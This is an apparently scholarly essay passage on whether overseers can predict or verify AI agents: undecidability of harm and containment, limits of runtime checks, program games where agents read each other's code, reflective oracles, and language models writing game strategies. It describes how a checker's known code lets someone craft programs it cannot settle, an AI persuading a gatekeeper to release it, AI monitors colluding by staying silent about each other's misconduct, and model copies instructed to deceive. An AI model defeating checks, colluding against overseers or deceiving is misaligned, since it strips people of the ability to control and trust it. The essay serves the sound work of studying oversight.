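Alfonseca and colleagues applied a reduction of this kind to the control of superintelligent AI. Their paper dates from 2016 but attracted press attention when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021. They assume that the overseer already has a perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm, written in a precise programming language. To apply them, the overseer needs a procedure `Harm(R, D)` that decides whether program `R` will harm people when its input is `D`, the state of the world. A second procedure then blocks `R` if the answer is yes.

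The proof that `Harm` cannot exist uses a program called `HaltHarm`. `HaltHarm` takes a program `T` and an input `I`, runs `T` on `I` in isolation from the outside world, and then calls `HarmHumans`, a routine that harms people and finishes. It therefore does harm exactly when `T` stops on `I`, so applying `Harm` to it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof is sound, and it assumes only that `HarmHumans` is harmful and that running an isolated program is not, so it needs no full definition of harm.

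The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so to apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language includes an operation like `HarmHumans`. They conclude that nobody can compute whether a superintelligence will do harm, and therefore that nobody can contain one.

An agent's ability to run every program doesn't by itself make it undecidable whether the agent will do harm. Consider a program that runs whatever it receives in isolation, throws away the result and prints "finished". It can simulate any Turing machine, and the language it is written in may well include `HarmHumans`, but its code never calls that routine. Anyone who reads the code can see that it is harmless on every input. Harm becomes undecidable only if the agent's harmful action also depends on the outcome of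 an arbitrary program.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox raises a different objection here, that intelligence depends partly on speed, since few people would be impressed by a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. If so, intelligence is not a behavioural property in the strict sense, and Rice's theorem does not apply. He thinks the same is true of containment. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and produce the same output as a machine that never wrote it, but anyone watching the tape would have learned the secret. Fox concludes that nobody has yet shown containment to be undecidable.

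He is right that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to such properties, but a reduction can often prove them undecidable. For example, a machine that runs `T` on `I` and then outputs the secret stays contained exactly when `T` never stops, provided that running `T` does not itself count as a leak.

Adding a time limit to the property doesn't always make it decidable either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes a program that takes a number *n* and runs `T` on `I` for *n* steps. The program loops forever if `T` has stopped by then, and answers if it hasn't. The program meets a generous deadline on every input exactly when `T` never stops on `I`, so no procedure can decide in general whether a program meets such a deadline.

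Fox suspects that containment is undecidable. He cites five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, succeeding three times. But these experiments test how well gatekeepers resist persuasion, so they are not evidence about whether a decision procedure exists.

### Overseers study particular programs

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted the theorem in their 2021 reply but denied that it makes AI safety impossible. Like the commenters on LessWrong, they objected that an overseer studies a particular program, not an arbitrary one. They pointed out that engineers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. They compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

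CSER also challenged the assumption that a superintelligence would run any program on any input. Its developers could build it not to run arbitrary subroutines, and a useful system would in any case mostly run programs likely to end and to help with its task. Alfonseca and colleagues had supported the assumption with Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that people can carry out any program in this sense, but hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle.

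An example in the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues now supports the reply. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts, having written at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, the best known machine with five states and two symbols halted after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine halts after more steps than that. Anyone can now decide whether one of these machines halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. Every five-state case has been settled, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

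The reply is weaker against an agent that runs whatever code it receives, such as Franco and Gershenson's agent with its tool. `HaltHarm` is a particular two-line program, but no matter how closely an overseer studies it, they have no method for deciding which inputs will lead it to do harm. The overseer therefore needs CSER's other suggestion, an agent that does not run arbitrary code.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defends concentrating on the worst case. He grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. But he argues that in AI safety, as in cryptography, a full solution would have to handle the hardest case, which he takes to be a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He notes that a method that handled this case would handle easier ones too. But a proof that no method can handle the hardest case would not show that none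 can handle the agent someone is about to deploy. The worst case matters most when an opponent chooses the program and knows the overseer's method.

### Safe programs without a proof of safety

Even if an agent takes no input, and so has only one possible run, the overseer may be unable to prove the correct answer. For any given sound checker, the program that searched for a certificate of its own harmlessness is an example. Every sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs.

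To see why, suppose that a sound proof system, whose proofs a computer can check, could prove all but finitely many safe programs safe. We could add the safety of each exception as an axiom, and every safe program would then have a proof. To decide whether a given program presses, we could run it while searching through all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards. Eventually we would either see it press or find a proof that it never will. No procedure can decide this for all programs, so the system must miss infinitely many safe ones.

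For the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics is based, one example is a program that works through all their consequences and presses the button if it finds a contradiction. Nearly all mathematicians believe that these axioms are consistent, and therefore that the program never presses the button. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the program never presses the button.

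However, CSER is right that some correct method exists for any particular program. Stronger axioms can prove that this program is safe, though an overseer would need a reason to trust them. Valmari (2013) explains in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* that every halting tester that never gives a wrong answer but may answer "I don't know" fails on infinitely many instances. Yet some tester can solve each instance, since someone could add the right answer to it, but an overseer would have to know that answer already.

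### A program whose safety nobody knows

The agent in the first section that pressed or waited raised an open question only about all of its inputs together. The following program takes no input, and nobody knows what its single run will do:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
press()
```

Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and presses the button if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The paper notes that the conjecture has no known exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

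He also ran a version of the program with step limits ranging from ten to a million. It passed every time, and in the longest run it examined the even numbers up to 2,000,004. For comparison, he wrote a program that misbehaves if it finds an exception to the claim that every square is below one million. The test caught it at step 1,001. Such a test can detect misbehaviour only if it happens before the test ends.

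As with the earlier agent, the question is unsolved rather than undecidable, and a mathematician might yet settle it. Few programmers would write such a program by accident. CSER similarly says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

### What watching a program can confirm

Anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it press the button if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but no amount of watching will show that the conjecture is true. Similarly, for any rule that forbids an action, we can confirm a violation by watching the program, but no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies. If one could, we could run it while watching the program, and eventually we would either see a violation or get confirmation of compliance. We could then decide whether any given program breaks the rule, which Rice's theorem shows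 is impossible.

For some other rules, neither violations nor compliance can be confirmed in general. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must answer every request. Watching the program can't confirm compliance, because even after a thousand answers it may fail to answer the next request. Watching can't confirm violations either, because a program that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. To prove that no procedure can confirm every violation, he describes a program that ignores the request, runs `M` on `w`, and answers if `M` stops. This program breaks the rule exactly when `M` never stops on `w`, so a procedure that confirmed every violation would also confirm every case of not halting. We could then decide the halting problem by running that procedure alongside `M`, which is impossible. The same result for compliance follows from the program described earlier, which loops forever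 if `T` stops within *n* steps.

Another rule he considers is that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it is given. An overseer might run two copies, one with each secret, and compare the reports. Reports that have matched so far may still differ later, and if one copy has published more than the other, the slower copy may still catch up. The overseer has proof of a leak only if the reports contain different entries at the same position. A program can break the rule without this ever happening, for example if one copy publishes a line and the other never publishes anything.

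Pérez-Acle also gives a general test. A behavioural property is confirmable if and only if a procedure can list finite records of visible behaviour such that every program with the property produces at least one listed record and every program without it produces none. "Presses the button" passes this test because a record that ends with a press shows that the program has the property. "Never presses the button" fails because a press could still follow any finite record without one.

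Whether a rule permits `idle`, the program from the proof of Rice's theorem, shows which side of the rule is not confirmable. At the start, every other program looks like `idle` to an observer. Compliance is therefore not confirmable when a rule permits `idle`, as rules against doing something generally do, and violations are not confirmable when a rule forbids it, as a duty to answer does.

He advises people who write rules for AI agents to require actions that an overseer can see, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. A finite record can establish that a program did this, and nothing the program does later can change that. Compliance is then easier to confirm, but the rule may achieve something different, because a program can publish the statement and then press the button.

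### How common the hard cases are

Undecidability means that every method fails on some programs, but does not show how many. If the failures were rare enough, an overseer might be able to ignore them.

To measure this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent of the programs performed the forbidden operation. He then measured how many of these unsafe programs would pass a test that ran each one for a fixed number of steps. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the longest unsafe programs and none of the shortest. With 16 steps, it missed 2.9 per cent of the longest, and with 32 steps 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

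These figures leave out programs whose behaviour none of his methods could settle. Those probably include the hardest cases, programs that break the rule only after an enormous number of steps. The experiment does show that most random programs that break the rule do so almost immediately. At every length, the median program among those that broke it first did so between its second and sixth steps.

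Longer tests did not help with the rule about secrets. Whether the test lasted 64 steps or 4,096, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the rejected programs at two test lengths, and all of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but faster for one secret than for the other. The test stopped both copies at the same moment, so it compared reports of unequal length.

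*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a fast procedure that decides halting for almost all Turing machines of one common type. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules to move a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. As the number of states grows, the proportion of machines that the procedure can settle approaches 100 per cent.

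The proof works because the tape has a left end. The head starts there, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off and the computation ends, though this doesn't count as halting. Each time a machine enters a state for the first time, half of the possible rules move the head left and half move it right, so until a state repeats, the heads of randomly chosen machines move as if by coin tosses. A random walk that starts at the end of the tape eventually falls off with probability 1, and about half of all machines fall off at the first step. A machine with many states will almost certainly fall off before repeating one, so the procedure only has to run an *n*-state machine for *n* steps.

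This result reflects the end of the tape more than the difficulty of interesting programs. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head can't fall off and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov called this sensitivity to the choice of machine unsatisfactory. For two-way tapes they could offer only a trivial method, which settles the roughly 13.5 per cent of machines that have no rule leading to the halting state. It was still an open question in 2015 whether some method settles almost all two-way machines (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*).

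Nancy Lynch had earlier shown that the proportion of programs a tester cannot settle can change completely with the way programs are encoded. Valmari, who surveys her results, calls such programs hard for that tester. Lynch numbered all programs and examined what proportion of the first *i* were hard as *i* grew. With one numbering, the proportion approaches 100 per cent for every tester, while with another, some tester brings it down towards zero.

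Valmari illustrates the second case with an invented language, SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program's text consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++, and otherwise it stops immediately. People can write any C++ program in this language by adding enough spaces. But nearly all texts are programs that stop immediately, so a tester that recognised only these would settle almost every program without helping with any that people want to run.

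Lynch obtained a stronger result for encodings that do not waste space in this way. Valmari applies it to languages in which a program can carry any data after its code. In these languages, once programs are long enough, every tester that is never wrong fails on at least a fixed proportion of them, and this minimum is the same for all testers.

A simpler argument shows why the proportion cannot fall to zero for any one tester. A program can run the tester on its own text and do the opposite of what the tester reports. Adding any data after the code gives another program that the tester cannot settle. If the code is *a* characters long and the alphabet has *k* characters, then one in every *k*^*a* texts of any greater length starts with this code. This proportion is constant but may be tiny. If the code is 1,000 bytes long, the argument guarantees only one hard case in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts.

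Bienvenu and colleagues prove similar results for any language into which programs from every other language can be translated with at most a fixed number of extra characters. They also show that in such languages the proportion of programs that halt never settles to a limit as length increases. A paper on *real world halting* proves that, for an existing language with only eight characters, any procedure that tries to decide halting is wrong for at least a constant proportion of programs at infinitely many lengths. Valmari found it surprisingly difficult to establish whether a language like C++ meets the conditions for such theorems. The answer also depends on what counts as a program, because if we include texts that do not compile, halting is trivial to decide for almost every text.

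All these proportions treat every text of a given length as equally likely. The programmers and training processes that produce agents do not pick texts at random, so none of these proportions is the chance that an overseer's method will fail on a real agent. A programmer who wants overseers to understand an agent can avoid the known hard cases, but one who has a checker's code and wants to defeat it can write a hard case deliberately.

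## Agents that read each other's code or their own forecast

Overseers are not the only ones who might use an agent's code to predict it. Other agents might too, and if two agents do this to each other, each is both predictor and predicted. Suppose that each must either cooperate or defect, and that both run this program, which makes whatever choice its opponent makes:

```
def copycat(opponent):
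    return run(opponent, copycat)
```

Here `run(p, q)` runs program `p` with `q` as its opponent and returns `p`'s choice. When `copycat` meets a copy of itself, it runs the copy, which runs `copycat`, and so on, so neither ever chooses. The same thing happened when a predictor replayed a contrary agent that was running the predictor, but neither program here is contrary. The code is consistent with both programs cooperating or both defecting, but the run never reaches either outcome.

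In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so players who simply pick an action both have reason to defect. Players who submit programs may do better, because a program can make its choice depend on the opponent's program.

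### Matching the opponent's text

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. The program, usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0. Neither player can therefore gain by changing only their own program, which is the definition of a program equilibrium.

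The same method works in other games. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this theorem but calls the equilibria behind it extremely fragile.

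CliqueBot avoids undecidability because it only checks whether its opponent's source text matches its own. But programs with different text can behave identically. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots will both defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

### Simulating the opponent, with a chance of stopping

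Oesterheld's solution was to repair `copycat` by giving it a small chance of cooperating without looking at the opponent:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent, fairbot)
```

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last. On average there are 20 levels, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6 per cent. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this choice, and so on up to the real players, so both always cooperate. Each simulation uses different random numbers from the real opponent, but it still predicts the opponent's choice correctly because every possible draw leads to cooperation.

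A program that always defects gets 3 points in the 5 per cent of games in which `fairbot` cooperates without looking, and nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.15 points, well below the 2 points for cooperating. With these payoffs, two copies of `fairbot` remain an equilibrium for any stopping probability below two thirds. Oesterheld compares `fairbot` to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

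Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues note that it works even against a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. However, it can take a long time, according to the online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, and with three players it may never end. If the stopping probability is 5 per cent, a program that simulates both of its opponents starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow at every level.

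Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw its simulation depth in advance from a shared sequence of random numbers. A program at depth 0 acts immediately. A program at depth 3 simulates the others, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence it gives them so that they run at depth 2 or less. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are being simulated.

To use this method, a program must determine whether its opponent's choice depends on the opponent's private random numbers, which by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore check only whether the opponent reads those numbers during the simulation, and treat an opponent that reads but ignores them as if it had used them. With shared random numbers, these programs produce nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without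 shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can produce all of those payoffs.

### Searching for a proof of cooperation

A program can also look for a proof of what its opponent will do. According to LaVictoire, one of the researchers involved, this approach came out of a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, in April 2013. The first versions had unlimited time to search for proofs, so no real computer could run them. Critch limited the length of the proofs, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot:

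```
def dupocbot(opponent):
    if proof_exists(k, "opponent cooperates with dupocbot"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The function `proof_exists` searches all texts of up to *k* characters for a valid proof of the statement. There are finitely many such texts, so the search always ends. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

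When DupocBot meets its copy, both cooperate if *k* is large enough, but this is harder to see. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and such a proof would seem to need a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues put the problem to about 100 computer science students and academics in several talks. After about five minutes' discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

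### Löb's theorem and why two DupocBots cooperate

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement C, if a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C. This is surprising because the quoted claim seems harmless even when C is false, yet a system that could prove the claim for a false C could also prove C itself.

For DupocBot, let C be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. The proof of C goes as follows, if we ignore the limit on length for now:

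1. Write a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then C". A sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own code.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S, this gives a proof of C.
3. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true. This follows from DupocBot's code.
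4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S has a proof, then C is true. But that is exactly what S means, so we have proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, S itself now implies C.

These five steps prove C. Both programs find this proof and cooperate, which makes C true. The endless chain of proofs about proofs never arises, because S refers to itself in a single finite sentence.

The programs can find only proofs of up to *k* characters. The proof they need must mention *k*, but its length grows much more slowly than *k*, so it fits when *k* is large. Critch and colleagues relied on an assumption about how much work a proof system needs to check its own proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues later proved a weaker version that is sufficient. Their argument shows that some *k* is large enough, but not how large it must be.

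Checking every text in alphabetical order would take impossibly long, but Critch and colleagues note that if both programs tried the known proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They also describe a version in which each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 per cent if *q* is 0.95.

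CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same theorem implies that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when *k* is large, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot. Each copy finds a proof that the other will defect and responds by defecting, which makes the prediction true.

### What Duclaux and colleagues settled

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. Swapping the words *cooperate* and *defect* turns one program into the other, which suggests they make opposite choices. However, the proof system might treat the two words differently, so that one program's proof search succeeds while the other's fails.

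Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system that treats "cooperate" and "defect" alike, representing one as 0 and the other as 1 without specifying which is which. Swapping the two words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, as Critch and colleagues had expected. This holds for every *k*.

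Having a program's code can be little help in predicting what it does, even for the people who wrote it. Critch and colleagues also described a program, only a few lines long, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise they marked as easy, they asked what it does against an opponent that always cooperates, and they wrongly answered that it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large *k* it defects against every opponent. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects. It then does not cooperate, so the statement is trivially true. A proof of the statement would thus make it true, and by Löb's theorem a proof exists.

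To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues used Lean for their proofs, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines, but who wrote them matters little if the kernel accepts the proofs. A reader still has to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

The proofs cover twelve programs and settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings, which include each program with its copy. The other nine are open. In one of these, DupocBot meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. A human reader can see that this program will cooperate, since DupocBot is not CupodBot and no such proof exists. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most *k* characters that a search through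 all proofs of up to *k* characters will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

### When agents know only part of each other's code

Real agents may know little about each other's code. To model this, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program probabilities for which of eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reached a threshold, which they called the program's caution. They also measured transparency, the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the probabilities it was given removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

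For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which both players always cooperated in some equilibrium. They did this both for information about how the programs behave and about how their code is written.

| Caution | Transparency needed (behaviour) | Transparency needed (code) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
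| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, no population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, but every population did at 0.48.

These thresholds come from eight hand-picked programs and depend on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that the searches in the open cases fail. If the searches succeed, 959 of 1,000 simulated populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold at lower levels of transparency.

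Cooperation between agents may be bad for an overseer. For example, two AI systems that are meant to report each other's misconduct could cooperate by both staying silent. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling what such agents can learn about each other. They prove that program games have no new equilibrium outcomes if players do not randomise over programs and each can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

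### Why this does not refute the diagonal argument

All these successes involve programs that people wrote to be easy for each other to predict. The diagonal program from the second section has an equivalent here, which runs its opponent and does the opposite:

```
def opposite(opponent):
    if run(opponent, opposite) == "cooperate":
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

Suppose DupocBot found a proof that `opposite` will cooperate with it. DupocBot would then cooperate and `opposite` would defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. In a sound system no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects and `opposite` cooperates. DupocBot gets the highest payoff only because it defects whenever it finds no proof, and it does so without predicting that `opposite` will cooperate.

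`fairbot` does no better at predicting `opposite`. If `opposite` cooperates with probability *q*, then `fairbot` cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*. Since `opposite` does the reverse, *q* = 1 − (0.05 + 0.95*q*), which gives *q* ≈ 0.487. The simulated `opposite` and the real one use different random numbers, so they make the same choice only about half the time.

Duclaux and colleagues show that when a search fails, there is not always a short proof that it failed. Their example program, which resembles the one that searched for a certificate of its own harmlessness, looks for a proof of up to *k* characters that it will defect against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. By the same reasoning as before, it defects, but no proof of up to *k* characters shows that it will.

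Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot also fails to cooperate with opponents made of "spaghetti code", even if they would cooperate, because its search cannot analyse them. They regard this as an advantage, since it encourages other players to submit programs that are easy to verify.

### Forecasts that remain true after the agent reads them

Nobody can reliably predict whether `opposite` will cooperate with `fairbot`, but 48.7 per cent is a correct probability that it will. Could an overseer likewise predict an agent's action with a probability that stays correct after the agent has read it?

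Economists and political scientists faced this problem long before agents had readable code. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered whether publishing a forecast must make it false. A price forecast, for example, can change how much producers supply. Both articles concluded that a correct public forecast exists if people's response varies continuously with the announced figure.

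Take an agent that can press a button or wait, and let *r*(*p*) be the probability that it presses after reading the forecast *p*. The forecast is self-consistent if *r*(*p*) = *p*. At *p* = 0, *r*(*p*) is at least as large as *p*, and at *p* = 1 it is at most as large. If *r* has no jumps, it must equal *p* somewhere in between. (For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.)

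Suppose that *r*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so the agent is less likely to press the more it is expected to. An overseer who announces 0.9 is wrong, because the agent then presses with probability 0.36. Announcing 0.36 is wrong too, because it raises the probability to 0.684. To find the self-consistent forecast, solve

0.9 − 0.6*p* = *p*,

which gives *p* = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. If the overseer announces 56.25 per cent, the agent presses with exactly that probability.

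If an agent presses when the forecast *p* is below 0.5 and waits otherwise, no forecast is self-consistent. The true probability of pressing, *r*(*p*), is 1 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0 for any other, so it never equals *p*. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 0.5, then *r*(0.5) = 0.5 and that forecast is correct.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano extended this idea to all programs at once in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult as they run, even about their own behaviour. Asked whether a program that always finishes outputs 1 with probability greater than *q*, a reflective oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *q* and "no" if it is below. If the probability equals *q*, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds make all its answers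 consistent.

An agent could ask the oracle whether the agent will press with probability greater than 0.5, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the agent presses with probability exactly 0.5, so both answers are allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle exists that meets these conditions for all programs at once.

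No program, even a randomized one, can serve as a reflective oracle. An agent could copy the program, compute which answer it is more likely to give, and do the opposite, just as it could with a predictor that tosses coins in private. This doesn't work against a real reflective oracle because programs can consult it but cannot compute the probabilities of its answers.

### What a self-consistent forecast leaves out

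For the agent that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle's answers imply a 50 per cent probability that it will press the button. This is correct, but an overseer deciding whether to lock the button could have guessed 50 per cent without the oracle.

More than one forecast may also be self-consistent. Suppose an agent presses if the forecast is at least 0.5 and waits otherwise. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both correct, and the agent's code does not determine which one the overseer should announce. The overseer's choice determines what the agent will do, so the forecast works more like an instruction.

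A self-consistent forecast also does not necessarily show what the agent would do if it saw a different forecast or none. The agent with the response 0.9 − 0.6*p* presses the button with probability 0.5625 if the overseer announces an accurate forecast, but with probability only 0.3 if the overseer falsely announces that the agent is certain to press. An overseer who wants the button left alone may therefore have to choose between forecasting accurately and making a press less likely.

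### Language models in program games

Until recently, people wrote and analysed nearly all the programs in program games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand and write such programs.

They first gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the correct answers. To prevent models from relying on names such as "tit for tat", they also made versions without comments or informative class names, and versions in which random strings replaced every name.

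OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent correct on the original code, 88.0 per cent without comments and class names, and 84.2 per cent with every name scrambled. Reasoning step by step greatly helped some other models, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models seem to have followed the logic of the code instead of just recognising familiar names. But even the best was wrong about roughly one strategy in eight, while replaying a deterministic strategy gives the right answer almost instantly. The models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers, where even a perfect reader of the code might not know how a particular run would turn out. Newer models would probably score higher.

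In the second part of the study, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both copies wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The programs could read each other's code as they played. Before writing its next program, each copy saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

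The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one. In both games, the copies told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents. Copies of every kind generally scored best against those told to avoid deception, but exploited them only moderately.

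Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to model which kinds of copies would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the copies that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only deceptive copies was stable, and so was a population of only non-deceptive ones.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit for tat, responding to the opponent's earlier moves. In a ten-round game, a program can base its moves on what its opponent has already done, so it has less need to read the opponent's code than DupocBot, which plays only once. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would find cooperation that depends on proofs.

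Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see a safety advantage in having models submit programs, because people can inspect and test code more easily than a model's weights. An overseer who reads a submitted program may be able to work out how it will play in the current stage. The overseer could predict the next stage's program only by predicting the output of the language model that will write it.

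## Predicting a neural network's output by running a copy

An overseer who has a language model's weights can find out what the model computes from a known text by running a copy on the same text. This always gives an answer for a single forward pass, because the architecture fixes the amount of arithmetic in advance. An agent is harder to predict this way because it runs many passes and uses software, memory and tools between them.

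### Why a forward pass always ends

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from other positions. For each position *i*, it calculates a score *s*(*i*, *j*) for every position *j* up to *i*, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

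share(*i*, *j*) = exp *s*(*i*, *j*) / [exp *s*(*i*, 1) + … + exp *s*(*i*, *i*)].

This formula is called softmax. Attention then mixes the vectors at those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the vector at *i*. The second part of the layer takes each vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by another matrix. After the last layer, the network turns the last position's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

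*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the architecture using loops that run only over layers, positions or vector entries. The size of the network and the length of the text determine how often each loop repeats. The work grows at most polynomially with both, as *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) notes for a closely related type of transformer. In a simple network, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 trillion operations for a text of 1,000 tokens, plus the work of comparing positions.

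Melo and colleagues point out that each operation in such a network finishes, so any fixed number of them finishes too. The halting problem is therefore trivial for forward passes. Doing the arithmetic gives the output of any network for any given text, so predicting a single output is decidable by one method that works for all networks.

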